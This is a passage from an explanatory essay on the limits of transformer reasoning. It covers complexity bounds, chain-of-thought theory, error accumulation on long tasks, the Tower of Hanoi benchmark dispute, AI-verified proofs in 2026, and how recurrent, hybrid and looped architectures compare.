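In general, the procedure accepts t exactly when z follows from the rules. A long chain of Horn rules therefore becomes a long chain of attacks and defences, and a single pass cannot evaluate every such graph unless TC0 equals P. The park example avoids this problem because its ranking is complete, but a body of law with many partly ranked exceptions might not avoid it.

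### Short chains and real inputs

All these results concern what happens as inputs grow without limit, while every real model has a maximum input length. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that a transformer may solve the same problems easily when the input is short. In principle, a large enough network could even store the answer to every input up to its maximum length. The theorems are also about solving a problem perfectly, so a model could get nearly every case right without contradicting them.

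Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, note that under standard assumptions, a network with a fixed number of layers would need a width (the length of its vectors) that grows faster than any polynomial to handle the worst cases of a P-complete problem. Making the vectors longer is therefore a poor way to deal with longer chains of deduction, and adding layers is more promising.

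Vompa and Tammet's experiments support this. They trained small transformers on randomly generated Horn problems with up to 30 propositions, none needing more than six rounds of forward chaining. The models learned both to answer directly and to write out the derivation first. Random problems contain misleading clues. For example, a proposition that appears in many rules is more likely to be provable. So they added pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers, which made such clues much less useful.

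The 8-layer models were less accurate when they answered directly than when they wrote out a derivation first. This gap closed on problems of up to six rounds as Vompa and Tammet increased the number of layers to 128. Enlarging the position-wise networks in the 8-layer models did not consistently help. It was also easier to determine from the deeper networks' internal vectors which intermediate conclusions followed from the rules. This suggests that the layers performed something like forward chaining, although the evidence is only correlational.

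On problems that needed 7 to 12 rounds, written derivations still had a clear advantage. These were small networks trained on artificial problems, so the exact numbers do not carry over to commercial models. But the results suggest that a single pass can handle short chains, and that a trained network may need considerably more layers than the chain has steps. Some lines in the tax returns discussed above depend on up to 30 calculations, which may be too many for one pass. Only experiments could settle that, because the theorems do not give the length at which a particular model starts to fail.

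### Finding one answer through another

Peng and colleagues also derived an explicit inequality, using a different approach that needs no unproved assumption. Suppose a prompt contains n sentences such as "the mother of John is Helen" and n sentences such as "Helen is a doctor", and ends with a question about the profession of John's mother. Answering it means applying the function "mother of" to John and then the function "profession of" to the result, which is called function composition.

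In the proof, three people each hold part of the prompt. Grace has the sentences about mothers, Faye has the sentences about professions, and Xavier has to answer the question. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier one message but cannot talk to each other. Grace only has to tell him that John's mother is Helen. But Faye does not know that Xavier will need Helen's profession, so her message has to let him look up anyone's.

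If there are n people and n possible professions, there are nⁿ ways to assign them, so specifying one takes n log n bits. If Faye sends fewer bits, at least two assignments must produce the same message. Those assignments give at least one person different professions, and if that person is John's mother, Xavier cannot tell which profession is right.

A single attention layer faces the same bottleneck. At the position that has to produce the answer, each attention head computes a weighted average, which is one sum divided by another. The sentences about professions contribute a vector of d numbers to the first sum and a single number to the second. With H heads and p bits per number, everything the layer learns from those sentences fits in H(d + 1)p bits. The layer therefore cannot answer all such questions correctly if

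H(d + 1)p < n log n.

A layer in a large model could realistically have 96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number. The left side is then 96 × 129 × 16 = 198,144 bits. For 16,384 people, the right side is 16,384 × 14 = 229,376 bits, so the layer must sometimes fail. Peng and colleagues also prove a minimum error rate of R/(3n log n), where R is the shortfall in bits. Here R is 31,232, so the minimum is 4.5%, averaged over random questions and random assignments. With 65,536 people, the minimum rises to 27%.

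The conditions for this argument are demanding. The first example needs a prompt of more than 32,000 sentences and assumes that professions are assigned completely at random from 16,384 possibilities. With only 16 professions, 4 bits per person, or 65,536 bits in total, would be enough to record everyone's profession, and the argument would no longer rule out a correct answer.

More importantly, real models have many layers, and a second layer removes the bottleneck. The first layer can identify John's mother as Helen, and the second can then use "Helen" in its query to find her profession. With one layer, the query is fixed before Helen is identified. Peng and colleagues point out that a single layer can have the same problem with a question that requires no composition, such as "Where was Einstein born?", if the answer has to appear at the last token. The query at that token contains no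 information about Einstein.

### Several layers

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended this kind of argument to any fixed number of layers. Their task applies L functions, each to the result of the one before. The prompt lists the functions in reverse order. Since attention reaches only earlier positions, the model cannot use the earlier steps when it processes the description of a later one.

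In their proof, each layer corresponds to one round of messages between people who hold different parts of the prompt. They show that after L rounds, the person who has to answer can still be unable to distinguish between inputs with different answers. A transformer with L layers therefore cannot perform the L steps if

Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

where n is now the length of the prompt in tokens. With L + 1 layers, a very small network can do it. Like the one-layer theorem, this result does not depend on any unproved separation. It shows that a single extra layer can sometimes replace an enormous increase in width.

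However, the inequality is almost useless for predicting when real models will fail. For the layer sizes above, Hdp is 196,608. The prompt would have to contain more than 10⁸⁴ tokens with one layer, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe, and more than 10¹³⁵⁵ with two. Failures may well begin at much shorter lengths, as the one-layer inequality suggests, but this proof does not establish that they do.

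The order of the prompt and the restriction on attention also matter. If every position could attend to the whole prompt, a number of layers proportional to log L would be enough. Vompa and Tammet saw a related effect in practice. On problems of the size used in training, letting positions in the problem statement attend in both directions improved direct answers by about 8 percentage points on average.

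Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* presented these theorems alongside experiments in which older models failed at multi-step problems, and concluded that some such problems will always be beyond transformer-based language models. That conclusion is too broad, because the theorem of Chen and colleagues covers only a single pass. Peng is more careful in the article, saying that larger models can solve harder problems but that the problems can grow too.

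The complexity results also cannot explain why models fail at multiplication, although Peng and colleagues suggest that they go a long way towards explaining failures of this kind. In early 2023, GPT-4 correctly multiplied 59% of pairs of three-digit numbers but only 4% of pairs of four-digit numbers. Chiang lists multiplication among the problems in TC0, even when there are n numbers to multiply, so the TC0 bound does not rule it out.

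A further experiment in the article points to a different cause. Researchers trained GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplication examples, including three-digit numbers times three-digit numbers and two-digit numbers times four-digit numbers. The model then did very well on similar problems, but when it had to multiply a four-digit number by a three-digit number, it was right only 2% of the time. These problems were barely longer than the training examples, so the model had probably failed to learn a general method.

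## What written reasoning steps add and what they cost

A model that writes a chain of thought can carry out more successive calculations than its layers allow in a single pass. Theorists have worked out how much this adds. But each extra step takes computing time and gives the model another chance to make a mistake.

### How power grows with the number of steps

Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the main results, which depend on how fast the number of written tokens grows with the input length n. All these results assume logarithmic precision.

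| Written tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| Proportional to log n | Only problems in TC0, as with no written tokens |
| Proportional to n | Every problem solvable in linear time, but none that needs more than quadratic time |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Every problem that a computer program can solve |

The results in the two middle rows assume simplified attention that averages only the values at the highest-scoring positions. The result in the last row, Turing completeness, also holds for the softmax attention used in real models.

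A logarithmic number of tokens adds little because there are few possible chains of that length. With a vocabulary of v tokens, a chain of c log₂ n tokens can take v^(c log₂ n) = n^(c log₂ v) forms, which is polynomial in n. A fixed-depth circuit can test all of these chains in parallel, checking whether the model would have written each token at that point, and then output the answer from the one chain that passes.

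The single-pass limits on following rules no longer apply when a model can write polynomially many tokens. It can do forward chaining by listing one new conclusion at a time. Finding the next conclusion is a shallow calculation, because it only requires a rule whose conditions are all on the list already. The list can't grow longer than the number of statements in the rules. The grounded procedure for conflicting arguments works the same way.

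Problems outside P, such as deciding which side can force a win in chess on ever larger boards, remain out of reach. No program can solve these problems in polynomial time, so this limit isn't specific to transformers.

### Text as memory

The proofs for the last two rows show how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that sits over one cell at a time, and a finite number of internal states. At each step, it reads the symbol under the head, and a fixed table determines which symbol it writes there, which way the head moves, and which state comes next.

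The transformer writes one token per step to record the new state, the symbol and the move. It never stores the whole tape, which could be far too long to fit in a vector. Suppose the head starts at cell 0 and the first three steps are these:

| Step | Cell | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Right |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |

For step 4, the model needs the current state and the symbol under the head. The last token gives the state. Adding up the moves (1 + 1 − 1) puts the head at cell 1. The machine last visited cell 1 at step 2, when it wrote a 0, so the head now reads 0. If the head had never visited the cell, the model would look at the original input. Attention can add up the moves and find the last visit, but it computes averages, not sums, so the proofs need an extra device to compare positions exactly.

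A model could use the same method to track a licence that officials grant, suspend and restore. It would write down each decision in turn, and the latest entry would give the licence's current status.

### How many steps a problem needs, and whether training finds them

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri Bavandpour et al., 2025) proves lower bounds on the number of tokens a transformer must write to solve several standard problems, assuming each attention head reads only the highest-scoring position. For parity, the number of tokens must grow in proportion to the number of digits. Roughly speaking, this is because parity depends on every digit, and heads that read one position at a time cannot take in a long input in a few passes. Real models use softmax attention, which can average over all positions at once, so this minimum does not carry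 over to them. It may still be a better guide to their behaviour than the TC0 bound, because training seldom finds the weights that compute parity in a single pass.

The theorems on chains of thought show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training does find them for some simple tasks. The proof covers a one-layer transformer that has no information about word order and is trained by gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting weights. Given a starting value for a and a chain of updates such as "b = −a, c = +b", the model learns to write out the value of each variable in turn.

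One version of the task is like following a ball under five cups while someone shuffles them. This problem is complete for NC1, so no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve it in a single pass for inputs of every length unless TC0 equals NC1. The one-layer transformer provably learns to solve it when it writes out its steps.

How far the skill extends beyond the training examples depends on the type of update. On a six-position dial, exactly one turn leads from any given position to any other, and a model trained on short problems of this type can solve much longer ones. With the cups, many different shuffles move the ball from the second cup to the fourth. This ambiguity spreads the model's attention over irrelevant updates, and the model can only handle problems up to a constant multiple of the training length. Huang and colleagues also prove that the model can extend its range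 by training on its own solutions, doubling the length each round up to the maximum their setup allows. The network is far simpler than any commercial model, but the proof shows that training can find a step-by-step solution despite a limit on single passes.

### How small errors add up

All these theorems assume that every step is exact, but a trained model has some chance of error at each one. If steps fail independently with probability ε and nothing corrects a mistake, the chance of getting all t steps right is (1 − ε)^t. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With ten disks, the shortest solution takes 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 moves. A model would solve the puzzle about 36% of the time at an error rate of 0.1% per move, and about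 90% of the time at 0.01%.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula to calculate the longest task a model can complete with probability s, which is ln s / ln(1 − ε) steps. A model has an even chance of completing 69 steps if its error rate per step, ε, is 1%, and 693 steps if it is 0.1%. A model that is almost perfect at each step can therefore still fail nearly every long task.

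They then tested how well real models fit the formula. They gave each model a list of words, each with an assigned number, and asked it to keep a running total as the words arrived one per turn. The models had to answer without writing any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

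The error rate also rose as the conversation went on, which the formula does not allow for. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a set in which a chosen share were wrong. The more wrong answers there were, the less accurate the models became at turn 100, even very large models that stayed nearly perfect when all the earlier answers were correct. The errors did not affect Qwen3's reasoning models, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because those models worked out each turn without referring back to their earlier answers.

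Another test measured how many words the models could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 could not get past six words without written steps. GPT-5, which reasoned first, managed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. A sum can be computed in parallel, so the test does not fully measure performance on long sequences of dependent steps. Sinha and colleagues describe their results as facts about current models and "not inherent properties of transformers".

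The formula no longer applies once something checks the steps. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. For each move, the system calls a language model afresh and gives it only the information that the move requires. It repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each call is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the vote picks the right one with probability

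1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

When p is 99%, a system that makes one call per move has no realistic chance of finishing the puzzle. Requiring a lead of three votes raises the chance to 34%, and a lead of four raises it to about 99%. This voting takes several million calls to the model.

Voting, however, works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step and different calls make largely independent mistakes. If a model consistently misreads an "unless" in a statute, most of the votes will repeat the misreading. Someone also has to divide the task into steps beforehand, which is easy for the Tower of Hanoi but much harder for a legal dispute.

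### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. The models did well on small versions, but their accuracy fell to almost zero as the puzzles grew, at around eight disks on the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

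Lawsen (2025) replied within days, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that the tests were flawed. In one puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the crossing is impossible, yet the researchers had counted these cases as failures. Lawsen also argued that some Tower of Hanoi solutions were too long to write out. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for only 12 or 13 disks, and one model had written that it was stopping early to keep its answer short. When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models usually succeeded, although Lawsen ran few trials.

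Lawsen was right about the river crossing. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the cases with six or more pairs, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. The argument about length is weaker, since Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine disks, well within the token limit. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. Asking for a program also tests something different, because programs that solve this famous puzzle are probably common in training data, and a model can reproduce one without being able to carry it out.

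In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested both objections using Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time to keep each answer short, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. On the river crossing, they used only solvable cases. The model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which can take 200 moves, but struggled with five pairs in a boat for three. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty.

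One explanation for the Tower of Hanoi failures is that small random errors add up. In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), researchers asked models for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle. They shuffled the disks' labels to rule out memorised solutions and supplied an explicit rule for each move. Accuracy fell as the number of moves grew, following the curve that accumulating errors would produce.

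Some of the 2025 Tower of Hanoi results do not fit a constant error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made over 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve, although the procedure is the same. DeepSeek-R1 still failed at eight disks when Shojaee and colleagues removed the randomness from its choice of tokens, so its errors did not come only from unlucky sampling. Meyerson and colleagues solved the puzzle with 20 disks using fairly small models and a voting scheme, so these failures do not show a limit on language models in general.

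### A ceiling at about thirty steps?

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue more directly that the architecture sets a ceiling. In their main task, the model has to turn one ordering of 8, 12 or 16 numbers into another by swapping neighbours. The depth of a problem is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. They tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025, and accuracy fell below 50% at a depth of between 19 and 31, depending on the model. These are the ranges for problems deeper than 20:

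| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 17–42% |
| Chain of thought, with encouragement to reason for longer | 18–43% |
| Chain of thought, with the required number of swaps given | 21–48% |
| Access to a program that solves the puzzle | 76–94% |

They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 worked solutions, which raised its accuracy on these deeper problems by only 0.9 percentage points, from 18.4% to 19.3%. They had predicted a gain of less than 3 points if the architecture caused the errors.

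Their explanation is that attention spreads more thinly as the chain of thought grows, so each step is more likely to go wrong than the last. For GPT-4o, they estimate an error rate of 0.02 + 0.001d at step d, which doubles from 2% to 4% over the first 20 steps. The chance of a chain of d steps without errors is then at most about

exp(−0.02d − 0.0005d²),

which falls to 50% at a depth of about 22. This formula fits GPT-4o's results much better than a constant error rate does.

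The evidence that the architecture causes the rise in errors is much weaker. Guo and colleagues estimate that one attention layer in a model of GPT-4o's presumed size could convey about 18,000 bits, while an ordering of 16 numbers takes only 44. They accept that total capacity is not the constraint, and they have no proof linking capacity to the error rate. In the open models where they could measure attention, it spread out as the chain grew, but they calculate that this accounts for only about 11% of the rise. They did not measure the proposed cause of the rest.

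The theorems on written steps are also evidence against an architectural ceiling. A model could solve any of these problems by writing out the current ordering, swapping the first neighbouring pair that is out of order relative to the target, and repeating. Each step is a shallow calculation, and only polynomially many are needed. Some setting of a transformer's weights can therefore solve these problems without error at any depth, so the failures reflect what these models learned rather than a limit on what the architecture can express.

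A limit of about 30 steps also conflicts with results on the Tower of Hanoi, which requires the same exact tracking of a changing state. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is older than several of the models Guo and colleagues tested, solved the 31-move, five-disk puzzle almost every time. It may have memorized parts of the solution because the puzzle is well known, but a general limit would apply to familiar puzzles too.

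Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their training experiment tested one small model with a modest number of examples. Training raised the model's accuracy from 86.5% to 92.7% on problems with a depth of 10 or less. Results on deeper problems might also have improved with a larger model, more examples or reinforcement learning. Size mattered among the untrained models, since accuracy fell below 50% at a depth of 20 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 28 for the 70-billion-parameter one. The researchers also limited visible answers to 8,192 tokens, which may have cut off some of the longest attempts, and ran the reasoning models at medium effort.

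The large gain from the solver is weak evidence about why the models failed without it, because the solver returns a finished list of swaps and the model only has to call it and copy out the result. But the gain is useful practical evidence that these models were much more reliable on long, exact procedures when a program did the work, as was also true of tax returns.

### What the proofs of autumn 2026 show

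In autumn 2026, AI systems produced new and exact mathematical arguments, which computers verified. A proof checker, such as Lean, is a program that tests every inference in a proof written in a formal language and rejects the proof if any step is invalid.

On 24 November, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges connects any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. The disproof passed verification in Lean, a proof checker. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Sophie Huiberts (2026) describes the conjecture as one of the two big open problems in optimization.

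A week later, Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (*Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, 2026). The problem concerns well-behaved transformations of a space with infinitely many dimensions (formally, bounded linear operators on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space). The decades-old question is whether every such operator maps some closed subspace, other than the zero subspace and the whole space, into itself. An internal Claude model found an operator that does not, and proof checkers verified a formal version of its argument.

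That argument takes only five pages, so it is better evidence of originality than of the ability to sustain a long argument. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups is much longer, at about 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom Math's staff, produced a computer-checked version in 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

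These results show that current AI systems can carry out long or original logical arguments. None of this work would have been possible if errors inevitably ruined a chain of reasoning after about 30 steps.

The results do not affect the theorems about single passes, because the systems could write out their reasoning at length. They also do not show that a model is reliable on every attempt. The number of failed attempts behind a published proof is usually unknown. If each attempt at a problem had a 1% chance of success, 500 independent attempts would have a 99% chance of producing at least one correct proof, and a checker would identify it. Someone who asks a chatbot about their taxes usually gets one answer and has no checker. Even GPT-6 made at least one mistake on most tax returns when it answered directly.

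For normative questions, Lean can confirm only that a verdict follows from a set of formal rules, facts and priorities. It cannot determine whether a torn shirt is still in its "original condition", or whether a fire engine may enter a park closed to vehicles. Someone has to settle these points before the proof checker can verify anything.

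## What changes when the architecture changes

If a model's architecture causes a failure, a different architecture trained on the same data should fail differently. If both fail in the same way, either the architectures share a limit or the failure comes from the data or the training. Researchers have run this comparison on several alternatives to the standard transformer, mostly with small models and artificial tasks.

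### A permit that changes hands

Suppose five market traders, Ann, Ben, Cara, Dev and Eve, each hold a permit for a different stall, and Ann starts with the corner stall. Ann and Cara swap permits, then Cara and Eve do, so Eve ends up with the corner stall. If the swaps had happened in the opposite order, Cara would have it. State tracking means keeping a record that each new item can change, and legal work requires it whenever permits, debts or property change hands.

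This is another form of the problem of the ball under five cups, so transformers have the same limit on single passes, assuming TC0 and NC1 differ.

A recurrent model looks better suited to the task. It reads tokens in order and keeps a state of fixed size, which it updates after each one. In state-space models, a family of linear recurrent models, the update is

hᵢ = Aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ is the vector for the current token, hᵢ is the new state, and Aᵢ and Bᵢ are matrices. For the permits, h could have one entry per trader, with a 1 for whoever has the corner stall and 0 for everyone else. The matrix for a swap between Ann and Cara would exchange their two entries.

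However, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that two well-known state-space models, S4 and Mamba, have the same TC0 limit as transformers. In S4, the state-update matrix A is the same at every step, so it cannot change to suit each swap. In Mamba, A depends on the token but is diagonal, so it scales each entry of the state but never moves a value from one entry to another.

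Their proof covers any fixed number of layers. Starting from an empty state, the update written out in full is

hᵢ = Σⱼ (AᵢAᵢ₋₁ … Aⱼ₊₁)Bⱼxⱼ

Only the product in brackets seems to need many successive steps. In S4 this is a power of a single matrix, and in Mamba it amounts to multiplying ordinary numbers. Fixed-depth circuits can compute either product and then add up the terms. Intuitively, the numbers in Mamba can be multiplied in any order, whereas the result of a series of swaps depends on their order.

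### Two ways to restore state tracking

One repair applies a non-linear function to the state after every update, which produces a classical recurrent network. Such a network can track anything with a finite number of states, but its steps are hard to run in parallel, which slows training. The other repair lets each token select a full matrix, so that "Ann and Cara swap" can select the matrix that exchanges their entries. A computer can multiply these matrices in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on, so n updates take only about log n successive stages.

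Merrill and colleagues trained a transformer, S4, Mamba and the two repaired models to work out the combined effect of a long sequence of shuffles of five objects. Each repaired model learned the task with a single layer, however long the sequences. The other three needed more layers for longer sequences, as expected if the architecture is the cause.

The same three models also needed more layers on a second task that TC0 circuits can solve, so the TC0 bound does not explain why fewer layers were not enough. Either these architectures cannot compute everything TC0 circuits can, or a solution exists and training did not find it.

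The difficulty also depends on how the record is written. Tracking a chess game is as hard as tracking the permits when each move gives only its starting and ending squares, but it may be easier in standard notation, which names the piece. Similarly, if the register stated who held the corner stall after each transfer, the permit problem would only require finding the latest entry.

### Combining recurrence with attention

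Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design, changes its state at each token partly by multiplying it by I − βkkᵀ. Here I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged, k is a vector of length 1 computed from the token, and β lies between 0 and 1. An extended version doubles β. For two traders, with k = (1, −1)/√2 and β at its upper limit of 1, the two versions give

I − kkᵀ = [½ ½; ½ ½]  and  I − 2kkᵀ = [0 1; 1 0]

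where a semicolon separates the rows. If the state (1, 0) means that the first trader has the permit, the original version turns it into (½, ½), which erases the record of who has it. The extended version turns it into (0, 1), which is a swap. In technical terms, doubling β allows the matrix to have a negative eigenvalue.

Recurrent models have their own weakness, because a fixed-size state cannot store a text of unlimited length. Attention can look back at any earlier token. Hybrid models use layers of both kinds, and in *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether they combine the strengths of both by training small models on three tasks written as short computer programs. The first was to follow swaps among five variables, and the second was to look up one bit in a long list. The third combined them, much like working out which permit Ann now holds and then checking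 in a register whether it is valid. These are the results on the largest problems, with 128 swaps or bits.

| Task | Transformer | Recurrent | Hybrid | Hybrid without negative eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow swaps | Poor | Near perfect | Near perfect | 36.3% |
| Look up a bit | Near perfect | 67.6% | Perfect | Perfect |
| Both | Poor | Poor | Near perfect | 57.0% |

Guessing would score 20% on the first task and 50% on the other two. The transformer and the recurrent model failed on different tasks, as theory predicts. A small change to the update rule removed most of the hybrid's advantage.

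Steifer (2026), in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, proved a similar separation without any unproved conjecture. The proof does assume that the number of bits in each calculation stays constant. In the task, the model reads n bits and then a position j, and has to combine the bit at position j with the parity of the whole string. A three-layer hybrid can do this in a single pass, while a model with only attention needs a chain of thought whose length grows as a power of the input length.

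A model with only Gated DeltaNet layers fails if its state is too small, even with an unlimited chain of thought. The bits come before the question about one of them, so the state must store enough to answer a question about any of them, which takes at least n − 1 bits of memory. A longer chain of thought cannot recover information the state did not keep. Putting the question first would avoid this problem, which suggests giving a recurrent model the legal question before the statute.

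These differences are much less visible in a full-sized language model. Merrill and colleagues also trained a hybrid with 7 billion weights and compared it with Olmo 3, a transformer of nearly the same size trained on largely the same data. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. After both models had trained on long worked solutions, the hybrid scored higher on MMLU (80.5% versus 74.9%), but lower on problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition (55.2% versus 57.6%), and on logic-grid puzzles (55.1% versus 57.9%).

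The researchers think a training recipe adapted to hybrids and better software could close the gap. In smaller experiments, hybrids without negative eigenvalues learned from text about as efficiently as those with them, so the saving in training data may have little to do with tracking swaps.

### Repeating layers instead of writing

A looped transformer gets more successive steps by repeatedly feeding the vectors from its last layer back into its first layer before it produces a token. A related method, Coconut, feeds the model's final vector back as the next input instead of a written token. Both are forms of latent reasoning, in which the intermediate results stay in the model's vectors.

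*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) treats each problem as a circuit. A chain of thought can evaluate the gates one at a time, so the number of steps grows with the number of gates. A looped model can evaluate all the gates at the same depth together, so the number of loops grows only with the depth. If 1,000 conclusions follow from a set of rules in ten rounds of forward chaining, a looped model could need about ten loops, while a model that writes down one conclusion at a time needs 1,000 steps. But the looped model's vectors must be large enough to hold many intermediate results at once, and the looped model has no advantage if each conclusion depends on the one before.

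They also trained both kinds of model on four tasks:

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops | 8 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combine a series of shuffles | 0.8% | 100% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Decide whether a route exists in a network | 95.8% | 99.0% | 81.0% | 100% |
| Evaluate an arithmetic expression | 99.4% | 99.7% | 47.3% | 82.5% |
| Count the edits between two strings | 72.9% | 90.7% | 76.5% | 94.8% |

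The looped models needed far fewer steps than the models with a chain of thought, but each loop takes more arithmetic than writing one token because it recalculates the vectors for the whole input. The training also differed. The models with a chain of thought learned from the steps of a known algorithm, while the looped models started with easier problems on some tasks. The table is therefore better evidence about the number of steps than about which architecture learns more from the same data.

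Chain of thought has one theoretical advantage over latent reasoning. A model can choose each written token at random, which lets it carry out randomized algorithms, whereas latent steps are deterministic. One example is estimating how many combinations of facts would satisfy at least one permission in a long list, where each permission has its own conditions. Random sampling gives a good estimate efficiently, but no efficient method without randomness is known. If some problems of this kind can't be solved efficiently without randomness, chain of thought can solve them efficiently and purely latent reasoning cannot.

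Latent reasoning is faster than a written chain of thought but slightly less accurate. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) reports methods that reach 91% to 97% of the accuracy at 2 to 3.9 times the speed. In *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (2026), extra latent steps after a model had made most of its progress brought little benefit and sometimes turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

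### Stuck near an almost correct answer

Latent reasoners also slow down on harder problems. In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied models that start from an arbitrary internal state and update it repeatedly until it settles on a solution. They varied the starting state for Sudoku, mazes, number puzzles and visual puzzles, and found that on hard problems a tiny change could greatly increase the time a model took to finish.

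To see what happened during the delays, the researchers decoded the internal states into attempted answers. The slow runs spent a long time near almost correct answers, such as a Sudoku grid with a repeated digit or a maze route with a dead end. These states are like saddle points in a landscape, where the ground slopes up in most directions and there are only a few ways down.

They then trained a small looped transformer to solve eight equations in eight unknowns, using arithmetic modulo 3. Early in training, it settled quickly on wrong answers. After about 150,000 training steps, the wrong answers became unstable, and the model began to find the right one. The long delays appeared at the same time, because the model could now abandon a wrong answer instead of quickly settling on it.

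Lai and colleagues call such slowdowns an inevitable consequence of hard problems. They found a consistent pattern across several small latent reasoners, but this does not prove the slowdowns are inevitable, and they did not run the experiment on models that reason in text. The size of the slowdown depends on the model. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) compared two looped models on 42,023 Sudoku puzzles. Both took longer on harder puzzles, but one finished significantly earlier at every level of difficulty and was more accurate. A slow model can still reach the right answer, so these delays cause errors only when the model has to stop early.

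### Canon layers and the depth of reasoning

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, compared architectures on five artificial tasks, each designed to isolate one skill. The models in each comparison trained on the same data for the same number of steps. In the reasoning depth task, the model is given links such as "Ann → Cara" in random order and must name the person who is k links away from a given person, without writing any intermediate steps.

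Allen-Zhu's main proposal is the Canon layer, which adds to each position's vector a weighted mix of the vectors at that position and the three before it. In a standard transformer, only attention moves information between positions, even between neighbouring words. Canon layers pass information directly between nearby positions and add about 0.5% to the number of weights in a small model.

After training on chains of up to eight links, a standard transformer scored near zero on chains of four. With Canon layers, it scored above 50% on chains of eight. In a version of the test with longer names and up to 16 links, the standard transformer failed completely, while the transformer with Canon layers reached high accuracy even at 16. Across these tests, Canon layers made reasoning two to four times as deep.

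Because the data were identical, the architecture must have caused the difference. Yet Allen-Zhu calls it a gain in efficiency and expects that a standard transformer could reach similar accuracy with unlimited training. That prediction is untested, but other results fit it. Combining information only from nearby tokens can save at most about one attention layer, which is too little to explain such a large gain. In some runs, models with and without Canon layers learned one-link questions equally fast and differed only on longer chains. Allen-Zhu argues that a model learns short chains first and builds longer ones from them, and that Canon layers help training correct the earlier stages. If so, the standard transformer fails because longer chains are hard for it to learn, not because of a structural limit.

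Transformers could follow chains two to four times as long as the recurrent models Mamba2, Gated DeltaNet and a third linear model could, even when every architecture had Canon layers. Allen-Zhu attributes the recurrent models' failures to small errors in storing and retrieving links, which build up along the chain. The recurrent state was large enough, since Mamba2's 12 layers together had room for about 1.2 million numbers and the list of links took fewer than 1,700 bits in one version of the task. Recurrent models with a suitable update are therefore better than transformers at following swaps, but worse at following a chain of references, such as one legal definition that points to another.

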